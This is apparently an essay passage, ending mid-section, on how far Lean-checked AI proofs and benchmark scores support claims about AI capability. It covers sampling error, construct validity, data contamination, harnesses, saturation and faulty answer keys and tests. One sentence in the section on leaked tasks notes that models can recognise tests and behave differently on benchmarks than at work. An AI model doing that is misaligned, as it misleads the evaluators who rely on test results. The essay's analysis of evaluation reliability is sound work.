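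Regress is the problem of who checks the checker. People who accept a Lean proof don't need to trust the AI's reasoning, because the kernel will reject an incorrect proof, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains. The AI's translation into Lean matters only for the statement and its definitions. DeMillo and Lipton therefore list too much when they say that people must trust the AI's reasoning, its translation, the compiler and the kernel.

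DeMillo and Lipton are right that kernels have bugs, and that a single false theorem in a shared library could be used to prove anything. But the false Collatz disproof they cite got past nanoda because of a separate bug in nanoda, not because of the shared "architectural blind spots" they blame. Using checkers written in several programming languages also makes it much less likely that a flaw in one compiler would go unnoticed.

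The social process can also be less reliable than a program, as Hales found when referees could not fully certify his proof of the Kepler conjecture. Tired readers can make mistakes in a long proof, and recruiting more readers is much harder than checking the proof with another kernel. DeMillo and Lipton take the phrase "summer of Lean soundness bugs" from a guest post by Hales on Tao's blog, but mistakenly attribute it to Tao.

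DeMillo and Lipton raise a stronger objection about utility, asking what use a proof is if nobody can read it, even if it is certainly correct. They say that a Lean certificate conveys only whether the proof was verified, whereas a good proof gives people techniques they can use on other problems. They suggest that AI companies pick one interesting result, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions.

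But people have already used these results. One mathematician used a formalised result from OpenAI's release in new Lean proofs about class numbers, which measure how far unique factorisation fails in certain number systems. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge's own timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement of 6 October. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended his method to a wider family of functions, although its proof assumes three outside theorems as axioms. Rubinstein's 15 steps also came from a proof that had seemed unreadable. These examples don't amount to full human understanding, but they show that an unreadable proof can be a useful starting point.

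### Belief, knowledge and authority

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, takes a position between the two camps in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

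Friedman describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every step. For example, someone who doubts that a straight line crosses a circle at most twice can try to picture a line that crosses it three times. The attempt fails, and the sceptic learns why the claim is true. Lean replaces the sceptic with a mechanical check, so it can establish that a claim is true without anybody learning why.

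He is right that this is a kind of authority, but mathematicians already rely on authority whenever they cite a theorem whose proof they have not studied. Lean's authority is easier to test than an expert's, because anyone with a suitable computer can run con-leche on the Riemann proof or write another checker. Neither would give them the understanding that Friedman wants.

In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao said that the purpose of solving problems is understanding. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people to explore but are not destinations. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution, and an AI system that reaches the solution too soon may discourage people from looking for other routes. He therefore said that pursuing problem-solving alone any further would be "actively harmful" to mathematics. DeMillo and Lipton reply that mathematicians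 never treated the first solution as the end, and that they celebrated the elementary proof of the prime number theorem that Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found half a century after the first proof.

In the past, a mathematician who solved a famous problem had usually also invented new concepts, so universities could treat the proof as evidence of understanding. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, argues that AI proofs weaken this link, and wants academics to give credit for explanations that make an idea seem natural.

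### What the results show about the systems

The Riemann proof is very strong evidence that Claude can contribute to mathematics beyond what any person had managed, but weaker evidence of how often it succeeds or how little help it needs. Alpöge worked on the problem for about six weeks and chose the approach. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Computing budgets also matter to such results. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that OpenAI spent $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems in parallel on its Navier–Stokes result.

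With a reliable check, people can also use a system that is usually wrong. Suppose a system solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000. In 5,000 independent attempts, it has a 99.3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and a proof checker will pick out the successes. Without a checker, experts have to find about five correct answers among the 5,000, and they may choose a wrong one if it is persuasive.

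A system that can produce checkable proofs might still have other abilities, since choosing promising ideas takes good judgement. Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that systems could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A proof cannot settle which is true, because it is evidence only about a task with an exact statement and a mechanical check.

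In many fields the right answer may look worse at first. Copernicus proposed that the planets move around the sun in circles, and his model was less accurate than Ptolemy's, which put the earth at the centre. A judge who scored both on their predictions would have preferred Ptolemy's. The sun-centred model became clearly better only in 1609, 66 years after Copernicus published his theory, when Johannes Kepler published his elliptical orbits. Patel observes in *Terence Tao* that confirming a correct scientific idea can take decades, and nobody can use a check that slow to sort through 5,000 attempts.

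## What a benchmark score can support

A proof checker can't grade a translated contract or a radiologist's report, but people can write reference answers for a few hundred such tasks and count how often a system gets them right. Companies usually support claims of general capability with these scores. How well a score supports such a claim depends on where the tasks came from, what ability they represent and how the testers ran them.

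### A benchmark as a sample

If a system passes all n tasks drawn at random from a stated task distribution, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. A system with failure rate p would pass all n tasks with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds roughly 3/n. A system that passes 100 out of 100 tasks could therefore still fail about 3 per cent of the time. A company that wanted to show that its agent fails on fewer than one invoice run in 10,000 would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

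Most systems fail some tasks, and the evaluator then wants to estimate the expected score G. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the error for any marking scale from 0 to 1:

P(|average score − G| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

For an estimate within one percentage point, t is 0.01. Setting the right-hand side to 5 per cent gives n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,000 tasks. With 500 tasks, the margin is about 6 points. The formula is conservative because it holds however the scores vary. For pass/fail tasks, the usual approximation gives about 9,600 tasks if G is near 50 per cent and about 1,800 if it is near 95 per cent.

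These margins matter when people compare systems. If one system scores 84 per cent on 500 tasks and another scores 87 per cent on a different 500, the two could easily be equally good. Scale AI, a company that co-created the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, ranks one model above another on its leaderboard only if their 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap, according to its *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025). *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16 per cent came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

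The formulas also assume that the tasks are a random sample. Each task's chance of selection must match its weight in the distribution, and the draws must be independent, so four rewordings of one question count for less than four separate questions. The system must not have seen the tasks before. The distribution must also be the one the claim is about, and last year's refund requests may not resemble next year's.

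In Bean and colleagues' review, only 7 per cent of benchmarks relied on random sampling alone, and 12 per cent took all their tasks from whatever datasets were easily available. Using convenient datasets can bias a score in ways that are hard to see. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle harder arithmetic.

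Other makers deliberately choose tasks that current models fail. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, kept 2,500 of about 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models would get wrong, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. If a model answered 90 per cent of all expert questions correctly and the organisers kept only the questions it got wrong, it would score close to zero on the resulting benchmark. When a later model scores 50 per cent, nobody can convert that into a success rate on expert questions in general. The benchmark is still useful for comparing models, but its score does not estimate G for any distribution that people care about.

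### Whether the tasks stand for the ability

Even a large random sample of questions measures only the ability to answer questions of that kind. So a claim about a broader ability also needs construct validity, which means a real link between the test and that ability. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly.

Bean and colleagues checked how well benchmark makers deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each paper. Some of the results were:

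- 78 per cent of the papers defined the ability that they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered almost half of those definitions contested.
- Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 32 per cent of the papers compared models with people.
- 53 per cent gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers assessed 46 of the papers separately and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

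GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, was introduced as a way to probe reasoning. But a model can fail a problem because it misread the question or made an arithmetic mistake, and a model that solves them all may still reason badly about law. Bean and colleagues judge the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics, but call for more care in extending the result to "logical reasoning".

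Correlations between tests offer a partial check on construct validity. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others, which is *convergent validity*. The scores should also be less closely related to scores for different abilities, which is *discriminant validity*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses both requirements through a latent factor model, which in its simplest form is:

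x = λf + e

We can write a model's score on one benchmark as x = λf + e, where f is the model's unobserved ability, λ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and e is everything else, including luck. Benchmarks of the same ability should share an f, and benchmarks of different abilities should not. The second requirement is probably harder to meet, because newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, which makes scores on even unrelated tests correlated.

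Past correlations can also break down. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, has released three generations of its ARC-AGI benchmark. The first two consist of visual puzzles and the third of interactive games. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5 per cent on the first, and 83.9 and 81.7 per cent respectively on the second. On the third, however, Sonnet scored 72.44 per cent and Inkling 2.55 per cent. The testers may not have used the same setup for both, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

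### Test batteries as definitions

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines general intelligence as a good result on a battery of tests that covers every important ability. The paper derives ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities according to how people's scores on many tests correlate. The domains include general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, working memory and speed, and each counts for 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent, but these totals are now well out of date as a guide to leading models.

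The battery has an advantage over the phrase "most economically valuable work" because it turns a vague claim into a list that other people can check and argue about. It also shows where a model is weak. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but no marks for storing new long-term memories.

Like any average over tasks, the total depends on the weights, and the theory does not require equal weights for this purpose. An employer who needed only reading, writing and mathematics could give weight to those alone, and GPT-5 would then score 100 per cent.

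A deeper objection is that the theory comes from human data. A short vocabulary test covers only a small part of verbal ability, but it is informative about a person because people with large vocabularies tend to have stronger verbal skills in general. AI systems develop very differently, so the same correlations may not hold for them, and the two models with nearly equal puzzle scores are a reason for caution. A test battery would need new evidence that each test represents its wider domain in AI systems too. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is therefore better suited to showing that a system is not general than to certifying one that passes every test, because a zero in one domain is hard to explain away.

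### Leaked tasks and training for the test

A model learns from huge amounts of text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Suppose a system would get 60 per cent of a benchmark's tasks right on its merits, but 20 per cent of the tasks have leaked into its training data and it has memorised the answers. Its score will be

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68

An outsider who sees only the 68 per cent cannot separate the two parts. Bean and colleagues think such contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Other researchers tested models on newly written questions like those in GSM8K, and the scores dropped significantly, which suggests the original questions had leaked.

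Benchmark makers can put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. They can also keep some tasks private. Scale AI holds back some questions from Humanity's Last Exam to compare scores on the private and public sets. A large gap would point to overfitting. Tasks are difficult to keep secret when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because testers have to send the tasks there. For this reason, ARC Prize calls its test set for such models "semi-private".

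A developer can also raise a score without seeing any of the answers. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a model, all with a true success rate of 70 per cent, and tests each on the same 500 tasks. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 will score about 74 per cent by chance. The company keeps that version and reports its score. Over the years, researchers across a field do something similar by keeping the techniques that improve results on popular benchmarks. Using a program to generate new tasks for every test reduces both problems, but only for the kinds of task a program can generate.

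At the extreme, people build a system for one benchmark. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in ARC Prize's annual contests rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. This is impressive progress on the puzzles, but contestants have no reason to make their entries good at anything else, so the result is very weak evidence of general capability.

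Models can also recognise that a task is a test, a problem thezvi discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so they may behave differently on a benchmark than at work.

### The test setup: ARC-AGI-3

A language model needs a *harness* to play a game. This is a program that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the harness.

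*VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for visual tasks, describes how ARC Prize's organisers set the human standard for the games. They recruited 486 members of the public without special training and had ten of them try each game for the first time. They kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it (the higher of the two middle values if there is an even number). ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person can solve them all. A system's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with the people who succeeded.

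ARC Prize reports results under two conditions. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features to keep the model's reasoning as well and to compress the record of a long game.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
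| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the GPT-6.2 Astra figures are ARC Prize results reported in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The first row, from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, needs some caution. OpenAI titled its publication of the result *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, but 38.3 is almost five times 7.8. OpenAI's own starting point was therefore probably higher than the official score, and the two tests may have differed in other ways.

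When GPT-6 Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made this mistake. It also reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning.

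TNW's headline is overstated, though. The score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent between the two models with the standard harness, and from 38.3 to 99.9 per cent with adapted setups. Both comparisons show a large improvement in the model, and the harness also made a large difference.

The right score depends on the question. A customer who will use Astra through OpenAI's software, with its reasoning preserved, should look at the adapted score. Someone comparing models from several companies may prefer the standard harness, although it can put a model at a disadvantage if its developer designed it to work differently. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, rejects harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that are available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This is a sensible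 rule for claims about general capability, because a setting that works for any long task cannot contain the solutions to these games.

### Spending

A score should be reported with the cost of the run for the same reason that it should be reported with the setup. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the semi-private tasks of the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark while staying within ARC Prize's spending limit. A second configuration used 172 times as much computing and scored 87.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Someone who saw only the higher score would not know what that performance cost.

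More spending does not always mean a better score. In the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra cost $48,090 and scored 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort. At maximum effort it cost $26,098 and scored 62.7 per cent, because it used more reasoning on each move and needed fewer moves. Testers who allowed every run the same number of moves or the same amount of reasoning per move would have ranked the same settings differently.

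### Ceilings and floors

Most benchmarks give a system one try at each task and report the average. The average does not show whether the system fails on the same tasks every time. Here are two invented systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% on every task | 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth |
| One try | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in four tries | 99.99% | 90% |
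| Four successes in four tries | 66% | 90% |

A is more useful if somebody can easily check the answers. If nobody checks them, B may be better, provided that its owner learns which tasks not to give it.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanity's First Exam* that standard benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Benchmarks have become increasingly specialised and often count a single success as proof of ability. A model can therefore reach record scores in mathematics and still sometimes fail at things almost anyone can do. Such failures matter most in automated or urgent work, where people need to be confident that a model will succeed every time.

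Kelly and colleagues' benchmark, which Google released in November 2026, contains 544 questions in families of four closely related variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, and each solved every family when one success in repeated attempts was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and variants, they averaged 86 per cent. Some weaker models did far worse, and across all 18 the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

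Independent errors would explain part of the fall from 97 to 86 per cent, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time. The result for the leading models therefore mostly restates an error rate of 2 to 4 per cent. The restatement is still useful because small error rates add up over long tasks. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error, if it cannot notice and correct its mistakes. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, conclude that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score looks strong.

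The perfect ceiling scores are also somewhat suspect, because repeated tries help both models that guess and models that have the ability but use it unreliably. The answer to the question about the mugs is 4, for example, so a model that guesses small numbers will sometimes be right.

Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media, rather than a random sample of everyday tasks, and wrote new questions that were simple, relatable and shocking for a leading model to get wrong. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The 86 per cent score is therefore probably lower than the models' reliability on ordinary easy questions. The score also does not cover agents, because the researchers left out tools and multi-step tasks to test the model alone. The benchmark's strongest finding may be that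 visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and that giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

### Saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when its top scores no longer distinguish strong systems. El Filali and Bedar report that benchmarks now saturate in months, whereas image-recognition benchmarks once lasted for years. They cite Ofir Press, co-creator of a popular programming benchmark, who considers a benchmark dead if the best model scores 80 per cent on the day the benchmark comes out. El Filali and Bedar recommend a starting score of 0.1 to 10 per cent.

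FrontierMath Tier 4, run by the research group Epoch AI, met that standard. It consists of unpublished, research-level problems with definite answers that a program can check. The best score was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98 per cent and describes the tier as saturated.

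ARC-AGI-3 lasted about half as long. Soon after its launch in March 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 per cent in the adapted setup, though its score in the standard harness was still well below 100 per cent.

A saturated benchmark cannot rank the best systems. In ARC Prize's list of results, ten models released between June and November 2026 all score 98.5 per cent on the first ARC-AGI, but range from 89.2 to 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The missing 1.5 per cent on the first may be due more to flaws in its tasks than to the models' limits, since an error in an answer key can make a perfect score impossible.

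A saturated benchmark still shows that a system can do the tasks in it under the reported conditions. For FrontierMath this is a substantial result, because a model is very unlikely to guess the answers to research-level problems and could not have memorised them if the problems stayed private. It refutes the claim that AI systems could not solve mathematics of this difficulty. The score is less informative about the exact success rate, because Tier 4 has only a few dozen problems. A score of 97.6 per cent is what one failure in 41 or 42 would give, and even if the problems were a random sample, the true failure rate could be as high as about 11 per cent.

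The benchmark also remains useful as a minimum requirement. A new system that scores 60 per cent where older ones score 98 clearly lacks something, and El Filali and Bedar recommend such tests for checking that a change to a model has not damaged an existing ability. Evaluators can also compare the price of getting the same near-perfect score from different systems.

None of this carries over to other kinds of task. Scale AI wrote that even high accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam would not by itself suggest AGI or the ability to do independent research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Astra's ARC-AGI result impressive, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he expects many problems on open-ended, real-world work. He suspects the model does best where somebody can verify the answers. If he is right, benchmarks overstate a system's abilities, because their tasks come with answer keys.

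ARC Prize uses its benchmarks differently, to measure what it calls the "residual gap" between AI and AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Whenever models saturate one of its benchmarks, ARC Prize looks for new tasks that people can do and models cannot. On this view, the best evidence for AGI would be that people had searched hard for such tasks and found none, and the strength of that evidence would depend on the quality of the search. In May and June 2026, such tasks were still easy to find. Kelly and colleagues wrote 321 simple questions, each of which at least one of their five models got wrong. Six months later, the best model they tested consistently got 92 per cent of the question families right.

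## Errors in answer keys and automatic tests

A benchmark score is the share of answers that a grader passed, which can differ from the share that were right. Answer keys contain mistakes, grading programs reject correct answers written in an unusual form, and automatic tests miss faults. These errors mattered little when AI systems failed most tasks, but they matter a lot for a system that makes few mistakes.

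### The marking formula

Suppose a system is right on a share p of the tasks. The grader passes a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. The share of answers that pass is then

q = p·a + (1 − p)·b

and solving for p gives

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

If a grader passes 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, a score of 62 per cent means that the system is right 60 per cent of the time.

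The difference a − b is the grader's *discrimination*. A perfect grader has a discrimination of 1. If the discrimination is 0, the score equals b whatever the system does.

Low discrimination also makes the estimate of p less precise, because sampling error in q is divided by a − b. With 500 tasks and a score near 50 per cent, the margin of error in q is about 4.4 points. The margin for p is then 4.9 points if discrimination is 0.9 and 22 points if it is 0.2. The number of tasks needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/(a − b)², so a grader with discrimination 0.2 needs about 20 times as many as one with 0.9.

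Evaluators also have to estimate a and b. A small error ε in a shifts the estimate of p by about p·ε/(a − b), and the same error in b shifts it by about (1 − p)·ε/(a − b). For a system that is right 98 per cent of the time, an error in a therefore shifts the estimate 49 times as much as an equal error in b.

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested AI models as graders of 1,000 attempted proofs of olympiad problems. The models saw a reference solution for each problem, and human experts had already graded every proof. If the human grades are correct, Grayzel's figures imply these values:

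| Rule for passing a proof | a | b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lenient model passes it | 0.953 | 0.277 | 0.676 |
| At least two of three models pass it | 0.912 | 0.162 | 0.750 |
| All three models pass it | 0.777 | 0.068 | 0.709 |

Stricter rules let through fewer bad proofs but reject more good ones.

### When a system errs less often than its key

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, its answer key is wrong on 50 of them, and a system answers 980 correctly. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the key marks 49 of the system's right answers as wrong. The system's 20 wrong answers also fail, assuming none matches a mistake in the key. The benchmark therefore reports a score of 93.1 per cent, but 49 of the 69 failures, or about 70 per cent, are errors in the key.

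Once a system makes fewer errors than the answer key, most of the marks it loses are due to errors in the key. If the key is wrong on 5 per cent of questions, a perfect system would score 95 per cent, and a system that cut its error rate from 2 to 1 per cent would gain less than a percentage point. A score well above 95 per cent would be a warning sign, because the system would have to reproduce the key's mistakes, most likely after seeing them in training.

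Selecting questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 5 per cent of submitted questions have a wrong key, and that models always fail these but answer 90 per cent of the others correctly. Out of 1,000 submissions, the models will fail 50 questions with a wrong key and 95 with a right one. If a benchmark keeps only these 145 questions, 34 per cent of them will have a wrong key unless reviewers catch the errors.

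### Wrong answers in expert keys

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed the parameters, so that nobody could look up the answer or guess it. The answers are mostly numbers, because a program can struggle to tell whether two formulas are equivalent.

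GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's Codex software and web search, solved 49 of the 50 problems in a single run. At first it appeared to have failed several more, but when the experts re-examined those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with Astra's. Left uncorrected, each error would have lowered Astra's score by two percentage points. No agent solved the remaining problem, which is to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution to this problem plays somewhat on the wording of the question.

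Humanity's Last Exam was built from questions that leading models got wrong. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, found that about 29 per cent of the benchmark's chemistry and biology questions had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

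In *HLE-Verified*, an Alibaba project, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They confirmed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Many revisions changed only the explanation of the answer, which does not affect scores, but 624 changed the question or the answer. After these corrections, GPT-5.2's score on the text-only questions among the 624 rose from 14 to 52 per cent.

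Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, examined GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to the 202 text-only physics questions. The model had up to five attempts at each question and failed 98. Physics PhD students reviewed the failures and attributed 86 to the question or its key, four to the grader and eight to the model. In one question about the angles between stars, the key gave −√2 for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for two angles. That is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. The model correctly answered 2 − √2.

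After Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 questions and ran the model again, its average score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent. The rise alone is weak evidence that the questions were faulty, because removing any questions that a model fails raises its score. If the model had scored zero on all 86, removing them would have raised its original score to about 82 per cent. The result therefore depends on whether the reviewers were right to attribute the failures to the questions rather than to the model. Across the four benchmarks audited in this way, two reviewers of the same question agreed only 71 per cent of the time.

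The same project's audit of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, avoids this problem. Experts checked every question, including those the model had answered correctly, and found faults in 30. They repaired 29 and dropped one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent.

FrontierMath had similar errors even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. Epoch AI found errors in 42 per cent of its 350 problems, and in June 2026 it corrected 135 and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of 50 problems and removed seven. A system that solved every sound Tier 4 problem but none of the 19 faulty ones would have scored 62 per cent on the old version. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the revised version three months after the revision.

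The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This can happen because, under the marking formula, a better system still gets a higher score if a and b are the same for every system and a is larger than b. A faulty key can therefore be adequate for comparing systems but give badly wrong success rates.

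### Tests that reject good code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task gives the system a problem report and the code as it was before a human developer fixed the problem. Automatic tests, which the system does not see, then check the system's fix. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. Epoch AI once estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks were flawed.

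OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks (about 82), or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The true share of the benchmark may be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

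The most common fault, in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one particular implementation. One test tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description, so a working fix that used any other name failed. Another 18.8 per cent had tests for features that were not in the description. In one case the original developer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests checked all three although the task described only one.

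OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. The model's reasoning on one of them included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter the tests required. This suggests that the model's training data contained information about the real fix. A high score depends more on such leaks when the tests are more flawed.

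OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, at least 10 of those 80 percentage points must come from broken ones. Leaked solutions could account for some of this, and so could weak tests that pass an incomplete fix. Engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all the public tasks.

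### Tests that accept unacceptable code

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied whether code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified is good enough to use. It asked four active maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 fixes by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers judged whether they would merge each fix into the project's main code, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

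Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of these, and METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to compensate. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the automatic tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke different code or failed to solve the original problem.

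METR's adjustment applies the marking formula with the maintainer as grader, assuming that maintainers accept 68 per cent of good fixes (a = 0.68) and no bad ones (b = 0). If they also accept some bad fixes, the true rate is lower than the adjusted one. For example, METR's adjustment turns a raw acceptance rate of 34 per cent into 50 per cent, but the result would be only 41 per cent if maintainers accepted 10 per cent of bad fixes (b = 0.1).

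We can also roughly estimate the tests' own discrimination. The five models made 475 attempts at 95 tasks, and 265 (56 per cent) passed the tests. Based on METR's adjusted figures, about 32 per cent of the attempts were acceptable. If the tests passed all of those, as METR assumes in its main analysis, they also passed about 35 per cent of the unacceptable fixes, so their discrimination was about 0.65 (1 − 0.35).

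METR had maintainers review 31 fixes that failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found a wrongly rejected fix for only one task. OpenAI found many more wrongly rejected fixes because it looked at the tasks that a strong model kept failing, where such errors are concentrated.

Tests that pass bad fixes raise a system's score, and tests that reject good fixes lower it. Suppose the tests pass 85 per cent of good fixes and 35 per cent of bad ones. A system whose fixes are good 30 per cent of the time will score 50 per cent, and one whose fixes are good 95 per cent of the time will score about 82 per cent. The benchmark therefore overstates the weaker system's ability and understates the stronger one's.

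The models in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so the study does not show that models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. METR found weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant when it counted only models that had been the best at their release. Part of the gap between test scores and acceptance rates exists because the tests check how code behaves, while maintainers also care whether other people can read and change it.

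### How people repair a key

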